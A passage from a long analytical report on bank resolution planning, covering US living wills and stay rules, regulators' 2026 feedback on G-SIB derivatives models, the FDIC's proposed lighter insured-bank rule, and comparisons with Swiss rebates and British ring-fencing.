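The large dealers signed the protocol early, but hedge funds and asset managers had little reason to give up a right that protected them. So in 2017 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued stay rules, which took effect in stages from January 2019 to January 2020. The rules generally bar G-SIBs from entering into derivatives, repurchase agreements and similar contracts unless the client accepts these limits on termination. A fund that refused would have had to stop trading with all the biggest dealers. ISDA published a version of the protocol for the American rules in 2018.

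Like the bans on what a parent may owe, the stay rules are binding regulations that would remain in force if the living will requirement were repealed. Foreign regulators also wanted something similar, so resolution planning was only part of the reason for the rules. But in their feedback on living wills, the agencies asked for the change three years before they issued the rules, which suggests that the plans at least helped to prompt it.

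No American court has yet had to apply the protocol to a failed G-SIB. Even if it works perfectly, it only keeps existing contracts in place. The hedge fund could still refuse to make new trades with the London subsidiary, or let its old ones expire and take its business elsewhere.

### Businesses prepared for sale

After its parent goes bankrupt, a group may need to sell some of its businesses to raise cash or shrink. A buyer would want the business's separate accounts, its main contracts, a list of its essential staff, and details of which computer systems come with it. A bank that starts collecting this information on the weekend it fails will probably not have it ready in time to make a sale.

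The G-SIBs therefore choose possible sales in advance and write "playbooks" for carrying them out. American Express has also set up a virtual data room, where bidders can examine documents online, and listed what belongs in it. These preparations would also be useful in an ordinary sale.

Businesses that banks sold or closed because of resolution planning are much harder to find. The CLS Blue Sky Blog review reports that some of the 2017 plans included "the exit or sale of certain activities", but it does not name them. The agencies did not mention any such sale when they described Goldman Sachs's progress in 2026. Banks have also sold many businesses to improve profits or comply with capital rules, so a bank's claim that it sold one because of resolution planning would need checking.

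The clearest named example is a small one from American Express, which lists closing its bank's only Cayman Islands branch among its efforts to become easier to resolve, along with merging two insured banks and reducing its number of legal entities. Even these steps may have had other causes. American Express says only that they happened after its previous plan in 2017, and it was exempt from filing for almost five years of that time, until August 2024.

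Some companies also argue that they are worth more in one piece. American Express issues cards, signs up merchants and runs the network between them, so it sees both sides of a transaction. Its preferred strategy is to sell all of this to a single buyer, and it expects its alternatives, including separate sales, to raise less money. State Street took a similar view of its global custody business, which holds and administers investors' securities. In a 2015 plan quoted in *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, it wanted to keep the business together in a sale to avoid disrupting clients.

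The argument has some merit, since a buyer will pay little for a card network without the cards. But selling the two together leaves a company with few possible buyers. American Express expects the most likely ones to be large global financial institutions. There are not many of these, and several might also be in trouble in a general crisis. A sale to a G-SIB would also make that bank bigger and harder to resolve.

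### Unwinding a derivatives book

A large dealer cannot sell its derivatives all at once. It can let some contracts expire, pay clients to cancel others, and sell groups of contracts to other dealers. It can also "novate" contracts, which means another dealer takes its place in them. Each method takes time and costs money, so the bank has to forecast how much capital and cash its subsidiaries would need in the meantime. These forecasts feed into the bank's estimates of the total capital (RCEN) and cash (RLEN) its subsidiaries would need after the parent's bankruptcy.

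In June 2024, the agencies announced they had found weaknesses in this part of the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. According to Quartz, the problems appeared when the agencies tried different inputs and scenarios. A real failure would almost certainly differ from the scenario in the plan, so a forecast that works only for that scenario is of little use.

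Goldman Sachs, for example, had not shown that it could model unwinding its portfolio client by client. This matters because contracts of the same total size can cost very different amounts to transfer. Suppose two clients each have $10 billion of interest-rate contracts with a bank. The first client's contracts mostly cancel one another out, so another dealer would take them over for $5 million. The second client's contracts all lose money for the bank if rates rise, so a dealer would want $55 million to take them over.

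A model that uses only the type of contract estimates that $20 billion of interest-rate contracts would cost $60 million to transfer, or $3 million per billion. If the first client leaves before the bankruptcy, the model predicts that transferring the remaining $10 billion will cost $30 million, but the actual cost is $55 million. Clients whose contracts are easy to move are likely to leave first, so across thousands of clients these errors could add up and leave a subsidiary short of capital.

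In May 2026 the agencies reported that all four banks had fixed their weaknesses. Banking Dive quotes the letters on what each bank had improved.

| Bank | Improvement reported by the agencies |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Can estimate the cost of unwinding its positions as of dates outside its normal reporting schedule |
| Citigroup | Can forecast each material entity's finances, with daily reporting, and adjust its assumptions to the kind of stress |
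| Goldman Sachs | Can divide its portfolio by contract and client, and vary its assumptions about how easily each part would transfer |
| JPMorgan Chase | Can change the economic and market scenario and quickly update its forecasts |

Each improvement closely matches the criticism, which is good evidence that regulatory feedback changed what the banks can do. Citigroup's case is somewhat less clear because, in a note that Banking Dive saw, the bank gave much of the credit to its "Transformation", a broader overhaul of its systems and controls that it would have needed anyway.

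### How regulators checked the repairs

The agencies' letter to Goldman Sachs (Federal Reserve, 2026) describes such a check in unusual detail. To decide whether the bank had fixed the derivatives weakness, the agencies read the new plan and then looked for confirmation in reports by the bank's risk managers and internal auditors, who had tested the new models. Agency staff also tested some of the bank's capabilities themselves.

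In one exercise, the agencies asked Goldman Sachs to suppose its subsidiaries needed more money after the bankruptcy than its intermediate holding company had. The bank had to calculate the shortfall, find ways to cover it, and show how it would explain the problem to its senior managers and directors. It proposed selling assets faster, delaying less important payments, and borrowing from backup sources such as the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. The agencies concluded that the bank could find the money and send it to the subsidiaries that needed it.

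The exercise tested whether staff could respond to a problem they had not chosen, which a written plan cannot test. But it could not show that the money would be available in a real crisis, when buyers might pay very little for assets. Only the group's insured bank could readily borrow from the discount window, and the limits on lending to affiliates would keep much of that cash in the bank.

The agencies' review of the earlier plan also found that Goldman Sachs had let a UCC-1 filing lapse. This is a public notice that protects a creditor's claim to collateral, and it generally expires after five years unless renewed. The agencies did not specify which claim was involved, but they warned that the lapse could have undermined the bank's strategy. Support agreements like Goldman Sachs's depend on such claims, so a missed renewal could have let other creditors contest the money provided under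 them. Goldman Sachs told the agencies that it had made the necessary filings and added their renewal to its regular planning work.

The missed filing is a good reason to check a plan's details, even if nobody expects to follow it exactly. It also shows that a capability can weaken without anyone noticing, so a bank that passes in 2026 might not pass in 2028.

The agencies found no new shortcomings or deficiencies at any of the eight G-SIBs in 2026. In every earlier cycle, at least some of the banks had received a shortcoming, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, a law firm's analysis of the agencies' letters. The banks had improved, but the firm also points to changes on the reviewers' side: staff shortages at the agencies, a general move toward deregulation, and new Federal Reserve principles that encourage supervisors to rely more on banks'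 internal checks. It also found the letters much less specific than before about what the next plans should contain.

The absence of newly reported faults is therefore weaker evidence than the repair of the four derivatives models. The agencies had described a specific fault in those models and could see whether it was still there. Finding no new faults could mean that the banks had none or that the agencies looked less hard. The agencies intend to test more capabilities when they review the 2027 plans.

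Relying on a bank's own auditors is reasonable up to a point, because they have more time and know the systems better than a visiting examiner. But they work for the bank and may share its assumptions about how clients would behave. They can confirm that a model uses the right contracts and calculates correctly, but not that its forecasts of what would happen in a bankruptcy are right. Banks could catch some errors by comparing their models' predictions with what other dealers charge for transfers in ordinary markets, though prices would probably be much worse after a G-SIB failed.

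One G-SIB ran an exercise before its 2017 plan to prove that it could produce all the information for a bankruptcy filing within 48 hours, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog review. An examiner could repeat that exercise without warning and know by the deadline whether the bank had passed, but nobody can test in the same way whether hedge funds would keep trading or a judge would rule in time.

### The doubts about American Express

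The agencies were less satisfied with American Express. In September 2026 they had doubts about its plan but made no formal finding against it. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a separate letter to the company and a template letter for other large banks below the G-SIB tier, so the agencies evidently had particular concerns about American Express.

Some of the difficulties may come from the company's strategy, which, unlike the G-SIBs' single-point-of-entry plans, puts the parent, the main operating company and the bank into proceedings at the same time. A bankruptcy judge and the FDIC would then have to approve parts of the same sale on compatible schedules, and a buyer would have to want the whole business. This was also the company's first plan since 2017, so it had not been through the rounds of criticism and revision that shaped the G-SIBs' plans.

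Comptroller Gould objected that the letter was vague and did not specify what would happen if American Express left the agencies' concerns unaddressed. The agencies could still take harsher action over the next plan, and he thought the changes most likely to protect the company would be costly and inappropriate for it. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* reports that he believes regulators have pushed banks too far toward "structuring themselves to fail" when they should be serving their customers.

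His complaint about vagueness seems fair if he describes the letter accurately. Goldman Sachs could fix its model because the agencies told it what the model could not do, but American Express would have to guess what would satisfy them, and might reorganize an expensive part of its business without doing so.

More specific feedback would still leave some uncertainty. The agencies can check whether American Express's data room is complete and whether its affiliates' contracts contain the right terms, but the company's preferred strategy also depends on a large bank bidding for it in the middle of a crisis, which the agencies cannot check.

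## The length, cost and usefulness of the plans

A bank has to write long descriptions of its contracts, models and data to show regulators that they are in order. Complaints about the length of living wills go back to at least 2014. In August of that year, Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, said the first group of large banks had submitted thousands of pages in 2013 without showing a credible way through bankruptcy. His page count covered the whole group's filings, not any one bank's. He thought the banks would still need public support if they failed and that the agencies should reject their plans, but he did not want less planning.

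Comptroller Gould makes a similar complaint as a reason to cut back the requirement. In his January 2026 speech, he describes teams at the banks and the agencies spending months, if not years, writing and reviewing long narratives with "interminable appendices and supplements". He argues that anyone who opens a plan will see that it was produced as a compliance exercise and that a manager or director could not consult it as a bank was failing.

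Part of the problem is that a plan has two kinds of reader. An examiner who doubts a bank's forecast of derivatives losses wants the assumptions, data and tests behind it, which can fill a hundred pages. A treasurer on the night before a bankruptcy wants to know whom to call and how much cash the London subsidiary needs by morning. Banks write their playbooks for the treasurer and most of the rest of the plan for the examiner. Gould's criticism is therefore stronger against the full plan than against the playbooks, though he wants regulators to reexamine some playbooks too.

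### What the paperwork costs

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting back IDI plans, the resolution plans that insured banks file with the FDIC alone. It expects the change to halve the paperwork for each submission and save banks about $68 million in all, averaged over 12 years, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

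The proposal would also reduce the number of filings and the number of banks that make them, so it should save more than half of what the current rule costs. If the $68 million saving is an average per year, the current rule would cost less than about $136 million a year, or less than $3 million for each of the 48 banks it covers. The biggest banks surely spend much more than the average. If the $68 million is instead a total for the 12 years, the cost is far lower.

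Even the higher figure is small for banks that each have at least $50 billion in assets. But paperwork estimates mostly count the time people spend gathering information and writing it up. They leave out what a bank gives up by changing its business. Suppose the resolution liquidity estimates lead a G-SIB to keep an extra $20 billion at the Federal Reserve when it could earn a quarter of a percentage point more elsewhere. That would cost it $50 million a year, more than 15 times the average cost of the paperwork. If resolution planning is expensive for the largest banks, the main reason is probably the changes they make to their business because of it.

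The largest banks also submit plans less often. In 2012 the agencies required a 165(d) plan every year. In 2019 they proposed longer intervals and more focused plans in the Federal Register, partly because the banks had improved since 2011. G-SIBs now alternate between full and targeted plans, so each submits a full one only every four years.

### Gould's case that planning became compliance work

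Gould blames the regulators for much of the wasted effort. The agencies issued new instructions only a few months before the 2013 plans were due, postponed that deadline to October, and later told the banks to skip the 2014 round. Gould says the agencies failed five of the eight G-SIBs in 2016 based on expectations they had never stated in public.

The agencies took about ten months to comment on the 2013 plans, which would not count as late under the current rule. Their February 2015 clarification probably did more harm, because it came only five months before the next plans were due. A large bank can rewrite a chapter in that time but cannot easily rebuild a model or move contracts between subsidiaries. Some of the confusion was hard to avoid, because nobody had written or reviewed such plans before and the agencies were learning from each round what to ask for. But they could have published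 their new expectations before judging banks by them.

Gould acknowledges that the process has improved somewhat and that smaller banks never bore the same burden. His worst examples all come from 2012 to 2016. They are good evidence that regulators handled the early rounds badly, but weaker evidence of what a plan costs or achieves now.

He also thinks the work continues because so many people depend on it. Banks and regulators have whole divisions for resolution planning, and consultants and lawyers, once including Gould, sell them advice. Their interest in keeping the work going may help explain why, as he complains, 15 years passed without fundamental reform. But a useful requirement would also employ consultants, so this interest does not settle whether the work is useful.

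The Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to file "periodically" and sets no interval. Gould suggests one 165(d) plan every five to ten years, with updates only where something has changed. A five-year cycle would be close to the present interval between a G-SIB's full plans, so the main change would be losing the targeted plan filed in between.

Reviewing plans every ten years would be a much bigger change. A five-year collateral notice like the one Goldman Sachs let lapse could expire halfway through that period, leaving the creditor's claim exposed for another five years before anyone outside the bank checked. Regulators could catch such errors through short, frequent tests, without asking for a new plan. But Gould also objects to the FDIC running these tests at banks supervised by the Comptroller's office or the Federal Reserve, because he thinks they give the FDIC an indirect way to get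 involved in the banks' everyday business.

### Hill's doubts about hypothetical failures

Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, objects mainly to the narratives in the plans. In April 2023, a month after Silicon Valley Bank failed, he questioned the value of having banks describe in detail failures that were "extremely unlikely to happen". According to Cleary Gottlieb, he argued that the FDIC and the bidders would decide how to sell a failed regional bank, regardless of what the bank had written beforehand. By June 2026 he was saying that the FDIC needed to reexamine its whole approach to planning for large insured banks.

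Suppose a regional bank writes a hundred pages on how losses on office buildings would cause it to fail and how the FDIC could then sell it to a larger neighboring bank. If depositors instead run because the bank has lost money on bonds, and the neighboring bank is in trouble for the same reason, those pages are worthless. The plan's list of computer systems, essential staff and main contracts is still useful, because the FDIC needs it whatever caused the failure and whoever buys the bank.

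The two best-known bank failures of 2023 did not follow the banks' plans either. Gould doubts that anyone had planned for the FDIC to set up a temporary bank for Silicon Valley Bank's insured depositors on a Friday and protect all its depositors by Sunday. Instead of carrying out Credit Suisse's resolution plan, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank.

### The opposite lesson from 2023

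The FDIC's leaders under Martin Gruenberg, then its chairman, thought the failures showed a need for better plans. The agency proposed a revised rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More*, in August 2023 and adopted a final version in June 2024. The new rule put more weight on bridge banks, which are temporary banks that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. Hill voted against the rule and later said it was based on the wrong lessons from 2023, particularly about bridge banks. The Financial Stability Board also reviewed the 2023 failures and concluded that the international framework for resolving banks was sound but that authorities needed to get better at using it.

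Both sides can cite a December 2024 report by the FDIC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog. In his speech, Gould quotes the report's finding that the FDIC's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature". He mentions only in a footnote its finding that the FDIC also needed to improve the IDI plans, which had suffered partly because the agency stopped collecting them from 2018 to 2021 and had too few staff to review them. The Inspector General evidently thought better plans would help.

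The FDIC paused filings because it wanted to rethink the rule. It asked the public for ideas in April 2019, in *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $50 Billion or More* (2019), but did not finish revising the rule until 2024. Some banks had been under the moratorium for five years, according to Mondaq's *What the Proposed Resolution Plan Rule Means for Smaller Banks*, a legal alert about the 2023 proposal. Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed only months after filing, when the planning system had barely restarted, so their failures are poor evidence about what a well-run system could do.

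It is doubtful that the FDIC could have run a better system. Under the 2023 proposal, 31 large banks would have filed full plans every two years, with updates in between, and 14 smaller ones would have sent shorter filings every two years. The FDIC would have had to review about 15 full plans, 15 updates and seven shorter filings each year. The blog bankregblog called this an optimistic view of the agency's capacity. In the final rule, the FDIC lengthened the cycle to three years for all banks except G-SIBs, which suggests that it saw the problem too.

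### Did planning make bank failures more expensive?

Gould suggests that planning may have made the FDIC worse at handling failures. He cites Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, who estimates that a sharp rise in the cost of resolving failed banks since the start of the financial crisis has added at least $45 billion over 15 years. Ohlrogge attributes $41 billion of that to new inefficiencies in how the FDIC resolves banks. Gould worries that planning contributed, and notes that the FDIC arguably did better before it received any plans.

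Bad plans do not explain the timing of the rise in resolution costs well. According to Ohlrogge, costs began to rise with the crisis, but the FDIC did not issue the IDI rule until September 2011. About 400 banks had failed by the end of that year, nearly all of them much too small for the rule to cover. Most of the banks that failed afterward were also small, and no bank large enough to file an IDI plan failed until 2023, so bad plans could not have raised the cost of resolving the banks that failed before then.

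The title of Ohlrogge's article, *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, suggests a more direct cause of higher costs to the FDIC's insurance fund. The fund pays more if the FDIC handles failures in ways that also protect deposits above the insured limit, whether or not the bank filed a plan.

Planning could still have done damage indirectly if reading plans kept FDIC staff from improving the auctions at which the agency sells failed banks, which Gould thinks they should have been doing. The 2018 to 2021 pause is a rough test of this idea. For about three years the FDIC had hardly any IDI plans to read, so its other capabilities should have improved if the plans had been holding them back. Yet the Inspector General found the agency unready after the failures of 2023. The finding that too few people reviewed the plans also counts against Gould, because a small team cannot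 have taken much effort from the rest of the agency.

The test is far from perfect, because staff were still reviewing 165(d) plans during the pause and the FDIC may have made poor use of the time. But Gould shows only that failures cost more after planning began, and he offers no evidence that planning raised the cost. The more modest version of his argument is stronger. The FDIC was still not ready after more than a decade of IDI plans, so the plans were clearly not enough.

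### Weak documents and strong guidance

Gould complains both that 165(d) plans are of little use and that the process reshaped banks. Both can be true if banks changed mainly because of the guidance rather than the narratives they wrote. The evidence mostly supports this. It is hard to find any change at a bank that came from writing a chapter about a hypothetical recession. The support agreements, the repaired derivatives models and, less certainly, the fall in the number of legal entities all followed specific demands in guidance or feedback letters.

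But the guidance worked only because banks had to file plans, which the agencies could reject and follow with penalties. To drop the narratives and keep the effect, regulators would need another way to enforce their demands. They could put the demands into a binding rule after public comment, which is one of the options Gould proposes, or test banks' capabilities directly and penalize those that fail.

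Gould objects to the reshaping on practical as well as legal grounds. He argues that the business of banking "does not include planning for one's failure", and that a bank organized around its own failure may serve its customers less efficiently. He doesn't estimate the loss, but there must be some, since a separate service company with its own cash and contracts costs more to run than an internal department. For a G-SIB the extra cost is probably justified, because its failure could hurt millions of people who never did business with it. Gould's argument is stronger for smaller banks, and he presses it hardest in their case.

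### The June 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a much lighter IDI rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The proposal would remove more than half of the content that banks must now provide. *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a memorandum from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the proposal with the 2024 rule in detail.

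| | Current rule (2024) | Proposed rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks file | Those with at least $50 billion in assets (48 banks) | Those with at least $100 billion, rising with inflation (32 of the 48) |
| How often | Every two years for the G-SIBs' banks and every three for others, with updates in between | Every three years, with notices of major changes |
| Failure scenario, strategy and valuation | Part of a full plan | None |
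| Public section | Yes | No |
| Approval by the bank's directors | Yes | No |
| FDIC's verdict | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the submission meets the requirements in all material respects |
| Tests of capabilities | Compulsory | Voluntary, in return for lower premiums |

Since 2011, the FDIC has asked banks to demonstrate how they could be resolved "in an orderly and timely manner". The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Resolution Plans for Insured Depository Institutions*, which quotes that wording, proposes dropping the requirement. Banks would instead send the facts that the FDIC needs to make its own plan, in a document called a "resolution submission" rather than a plan.

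Some of that information is newly required, and several of the new requirements come from problems the FDIC had in 2023. A bank would have to map its computer systems and name key staff who also work for an affiliate, since they might leave with the affiliate when the FDIC needs them. It would also have to give more detail on its derivatives and similar contracts and those of its subsidiaries, because links between the bank's contracts and its subsidiaries' had complicated some of the FDIC's decisions that year.

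The bank would also have to list the times each day when it stops processing deposits and loan payments. Suppose the FDIC closes a bank at 5 p.m. on a Friday, but the bank's computers keep sending transfers until 7 p.m. A customer with $2 million could move the money out after the closure, while another customer with the same balance waits until Monday and finds part of it frozen. To treat them equally, the FDIC has to know in advance when and how it can stop payments. This information takes up a line or two in a submission and could be more useful in a real failure than a long chapter of strategy.

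Some of the cuts are harder to defend. Banks would no longer have to identify most of the businesses that the FDIC could sell separately, or the obstacles to selling them. Hill is right that nobody can name the buyer in advance, but that is a reason to have more ways of dividing up a bank. If the FDIC can only sell a large bank whole, few buyers can afford it, and the buyer may be a G-SIB, as when JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic in 2023. Bidders could still ask about separate businesses during a weekend sale, but there would not be enough time to work out how to detach one.

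The FDIC would also lose most of its leverage. Under the 2024 rule, it can find a plan not credible and require the bank to resubmit it, and a violation can lead to enforcement action. Under the proposal, it would tell the bank which parts of a submission fell short, but the rule would no longer let it require a new one. Cleary Gottlieb says this would reduce regulatory risk for banks. If enforceable demands did most to change the G-SIBs, the new IDI filings would inform the FDIC but probably not change the banks that submit them.

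Cleary Gottlieb compares the proposal to the European Union's approach, in which the authorities write the plan using information from the bank. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, a speech at a conference of the European Union's Single Resolution Board, Hill (2025) praised the progress that the board and the wider system had made in building resolution capabilities.

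### Paying banks to be ready

Instead of requiring tests, the FDIC proposed to reward readiness with lower deposit insurance premiums. All large banks would get a cut of one basis point, and they could earn a further half a basis point in each of two ways.

The first is a test in which a bank would have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room for bidders with everything on the FDIC's list. There would be no partial credit, and the bank would repeat the test every three years. The second is an agreement to give the FDIC temporary access to the bank's main records, such as its general ledger and its deposit and loan data, so that the agency could build systems to receive the data if the bank failed suddenly.

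Premiums are based roughly on a bank's assets minus its equity. If that difference is $200 billion, half a basis point is worth $10 million a year, probably several times what the bank now spends on the IDI paperwork. Most banks that can pass the test should therefore want to take it, and they would have a reason, independent of an examiner's opinion, to keep their data in order.

The test would be easier than a real failure, however. Banks would get at least four weeks' notice, while Silicon Valley Bank failed two days after announcing its losses. A bank could pass by gathering documents by hand during the four weeks, even if it had no system that would work on a day's warning. The FDIC could fix this by varying the notice period widely, or by testing a few items without notice.

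The discount for access to data would start in the first quarter after a bank signed up, but the FDIC expects to need four years to reach all the banks. A bank reached last could receive nearly $40 million in discounts before the agency had connected to any of its systems, though it would have to repay the money if it then refused access. After that, the FDIC would return only every seven years, and the bank might have replaced those systems by then.

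Sullivan & Cromwell report that the two cuts together would reduce large banks' premiums by about $3.4 billion a year if every bank earned the full discount. Half of that, $1.7 billion, would be the reward for readiness. Ohlrogge's estimate of $41 billion in inefficiencies equals about $2.7 billion a year, so the reward would pay for itself only if it removed more than 60 percent of them. That seems unlikely, particularly as his estimate covers small banks, which could not take part. But the insurance fund held 1.43 percent of insured deposits in early 2026, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent, so the FDIC may have had room to cut premiums anyway, and attaching a condition to part of the cut gets it something in return.

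The discount also has a firmer legal basis than the compulsory tests, which are part of a rule that no statute explicitly requires. The FDIC must by law consider a bank's likely cost to the insurance fund when setting premiums, and a bank that is easier to sell should cost the fund less.

At the June board meeting, Comptroller Jonathan V. Gould called the discount creative but wanted clear standards for earning it (Gould, 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). He also wanted to know how the FDIC would protect the data, since his own agency had suffered a breach of bank information. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the proposal does not discuss cybersecurity. Gould voted for the new IDI rule only as a first step. He questioned whether the FDIC needs the information it would collect on digital assets, and said he would seek changes to the FDIC's structure and staffing so that it had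 less reason to expand the filings again.

### A second pause

The public had until August 31, 2026 to comment, and the proposed changes will take effect only if the FDIC adopts a final rule. Banks' first submissions would be due at least 270 days after that rule took effect. In the meantime, the FDIC has excused banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from filings due by October 1, 2026, and all banks from filing in 2027.

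The FDIC has stopped collecting most IDI plans while it rewrites the rule, much as it did in 2018. Both pauses were meant to be temporary, and the Inspector General later blamed the first for some of the plans' weaknesses. The risk of weakening the plans again may be smaller this time, because the FDIC has already drafted the new rule and wants less from each bank. But the facts it now values most, such as who runs a system and which contracts support it, go out of date faster than a general strategy. If a large regional bank fails in 2027, the FDIC may have to rely on old lists or ask for new ones on the weekend of the failure.

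The proposal would not change the 165(d) plans. The FDIC cannot rewrite the joint rule without the Federal Reserve, and only Congress can repeal the requirement. When the agencies released their letters to the G-SIBs in May 2026, Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expected to work with the Federal Reserve to reconsider parts of the 165(d) process as well. Cleary Gottlieb warns banks that the FDIC might want similar changes to these plans, with more operational facts and less hypothetical analysis. Such a change would save the G-SIBs a good deal of writing, but whether the agencies kept the guidance and the power to reject a plan would matter much more.

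## Results in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Union

American regulators relied mostly on the threat of penalties to make banks easier to resolve. Switzerland instead offered lower capital requirements, and Britain combined a law on bank structure with public assessments of whether banks could be resolved. In the European Union, the authorities write the resolution plans themselves. Comparing these systems gives some idea of which kinds of pressure change a bank's structure.

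Large banks in all these places started out with complicated structures. *Corporate Structures, Transparency and Resolvability of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Carmassi and Herring, 2014) covers the 29 banks that were then G-SIBs. On average, each had 1,002 majority-owned subsidiaries, about 60 percent of them outside its home country. The average had doubled since 2002 and had not fallen since 2007. Several banks had markedly more subsidiaries because the authorities encouraged mergers during the crisis.

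Resolution works differently in Europe, where an authority can wipe out a failing bank's shareholders over a weekend and cancel some of its debts or turn them into new shares, without waiting for a bankruptcy judge. This power is called "bail-in". A European resolution plan therefore describes what the authority would do, so the authority usually writes it.

### The Swiss rebates

Swiss rules require a big bank to have capital that absorbs losses while it is operating and a further "gone-concern" layer that absorbs losses once it has failed. The gone-concern layer consists mostly of bonds that the authorities can write down or convert into shares. From 2016 to 2022, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, could reduce the gone-concern requirement for UBS and Credit Suisse if they improved their resolvability. FINMA's *Assessment process for UBS’s resolvability* explains that only measures beyond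 the legal minimum counted towards the reduction. The reduction applied to the group and its parent company but not to its Swiss bank.

The Swiss Capital Adequacy Ordinance, as revised in 2016, set the full gone-concern requirement at 5 percent of a bank's total exposure (roughly its assets) and the maximum rebate at 2 percentage points. A bank with $1 trillion of exposure could therefore issue up to $20 billion less in bail-in bonds. It would have to replace them with other funding, so it would save only the difference in cost. If bail-in bonds cost one percentage point more than that funding, the maximum rebate would save the bank $200 million a year.

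In October 2017 FINMA gave each bank about a third of the maximum for what the bank had done by the end of 2016 (FINMA, *Large banks*, 2017). On the same assumptions, a third would be worth about $67 million a year. Both banks eventually reached the maximum.

UBS and Credit Suisse reorganised considerably. UBS created a new holding company, UBS Group AG, in 2014 and moved its Swiss business into a separate bank in 2015. Credit Suisse already had a holding company, and it opened a separate Swiss bank in late 2016. Both groups also set up companies to provide shared services. FINMA could now bail in the holding company's bondholders while the banks below it stayed open. If that failed, FINMA might still save the Swiss bank, with its domestic deposits and payments. FINMA cited these modular structures, and the speed with which the banks had issued bail-in bonds, when it granted the first rebates.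 It added that the parts of each group still depended too much on one another for money and services.

The rebate was probably not the main reason the two banks reorganized. A saving of $200 million a year seems too small by itself to make two of the world's largest banks do so, although UBS clearly had it in mind, since it told investors during the reorganization that it expected to earn a rebate. Swiss law required both banks to have a workable emergency plan for their essential Swiss functions by 2019, and FINMA described the separate Swiss subsidiaries as groundwork for that plan. The American rule on holding companies for large foreign banks also forced some reorganization. The rebate may have mattered more for the later improvements that raised the banks' rebates from a third of the maximum to the full amount.

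It is hard to tell from the end of the rebates whether banks had simplified only for the money. In January 2023 FINMA replaced the rebates with possible surcharges for banks that fail to remove obstacles to resolution, so banks still had a financial reason to stay simple. In March UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, and any change in UBS's structure since then could be due to the merger.

The takeover also showed that rewarding a bank for its preparations could not make the authorities more willing to attempt a resolution. FINMA said before the rescue, in a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, that both banks had "significantly reduced obstacles" to carrying out their resolution strategies. Credit Suisse had earned the maximum rebate, yet the authorities chose a takeover instead of its resolution plan. The restructuring may still have made a resolution more feasible.

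FINMA (2025) believes that it could now resolve UBS through a single-point-of-entry bail-in. It reported that merging the parent banks and Swiss units of UBS and Credit Suisse had helped. But it does not regard UBS's separate Swiss emergency plan as executable, because the bank still has to integrate that plan better with the main resolution plan.

The Swiss government has turned to stricter capital rules. In June 2025 it decided, among other measures, to make UBS's parent bank fund its foreign subsidiaries entirely with equity, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *Too Big To Fail*. The current rules require equity equal to 45 percent of a foreign subsidiary's value, according to the department, so the parent needs $4.5 billion of equity for a subsidiary it values at $10 billion and can borrow the rest. If the subsidiary then loses $2 billion of its value, the parent loses $2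 billion of equity, but its requirement falls by only $0.9 billion. With full equity funding, the requirement would also fall by $2 billion.

This matters for separability, because a parent that sells a foreign business cheaply in a crisis takes this kind of loss. The extra equity would make it easier for UBS to use its modular structure, but it would be expensive. WealthBriefingAsia's *Banking Crisis* reports that UBS would need about $20 billion more, phased in over seven years.

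### British ring-fencing

Parliament ordered the biggest structural change in British banking through the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. Rules under the Act required the largest banks to put their household and small-business deposits in a separate "ring-fenced" bank by January 2019. A ring-fenced bank may not do most kinds of investment banking. Barclays and HSBC both set up new British retail banks in 2018 to comply.

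The cause is unusually clear here because the banks had no choice, but that cause was the statute rather than resolution planning. In *Resolution Planning and Structural Bank Reform within the Banking Union*, a paper from late 2014, Binder criticizes European lawmakers for developing resolution planning and structural reform separately. Authorities and banks were already drawing up resolution plans for groups that later structural laws might force to reorganize, which could make the plans meaningless.

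Ring-fencing may also matter less in a resolution than the effort put into it suggests. The Bank of England, which would resolve a failing British bank, plans a single-point-of-entry bail-in for Barclays that would keep both the retail bank and the investment bank open. The ring fence would mainly help if the bail-in did not work, or if the group later had to sell or close part of its business.

### Public verdicts on British banks

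For most other changes, the Bank of England relies on assessment and publicity. It writes the resolution plans, while each major bank assesses its own readiness and publishes a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its findings on each named bank, without an overall pass or fail. The findings range from "no material issues" through "area for further enhancement", "shortcoming" and "deficiency" to "substantive impediment", which refers to a legal process for ordering a bank to remove an obstacle to resolution.

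The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022) covered eight banks and identified seven shortcomings at three of them. The 2024 assessment followed up on each shortcoming.

| Bank | Shortcoming in 2022 | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Analysis of its liquidity in a resolution, including available collateral | No longer a shortcoming, but forecasting needs more work |
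| HSBC | Planning how to carry out a major restructuring | No longer a shortcoming |
| HSBC | No central record of its less critical links to payment and clearing systems | No longer a shortcoming |
| Lloyds | Analysis of its liquidity in a resolution | No longer a shortcoming |
| Standard Chartered | Analysis of its liquidity in a resolution, including available collateral | Fixed |
| Standard Chartered | Valuation models that could not adapt easily to different scenarios | No longer a shortcoming, but valuations need more work |
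| Standard Chartered | Identifying and evaluating its restructuring options | Much improved, but planning how to carry them out is still a shortcoming |

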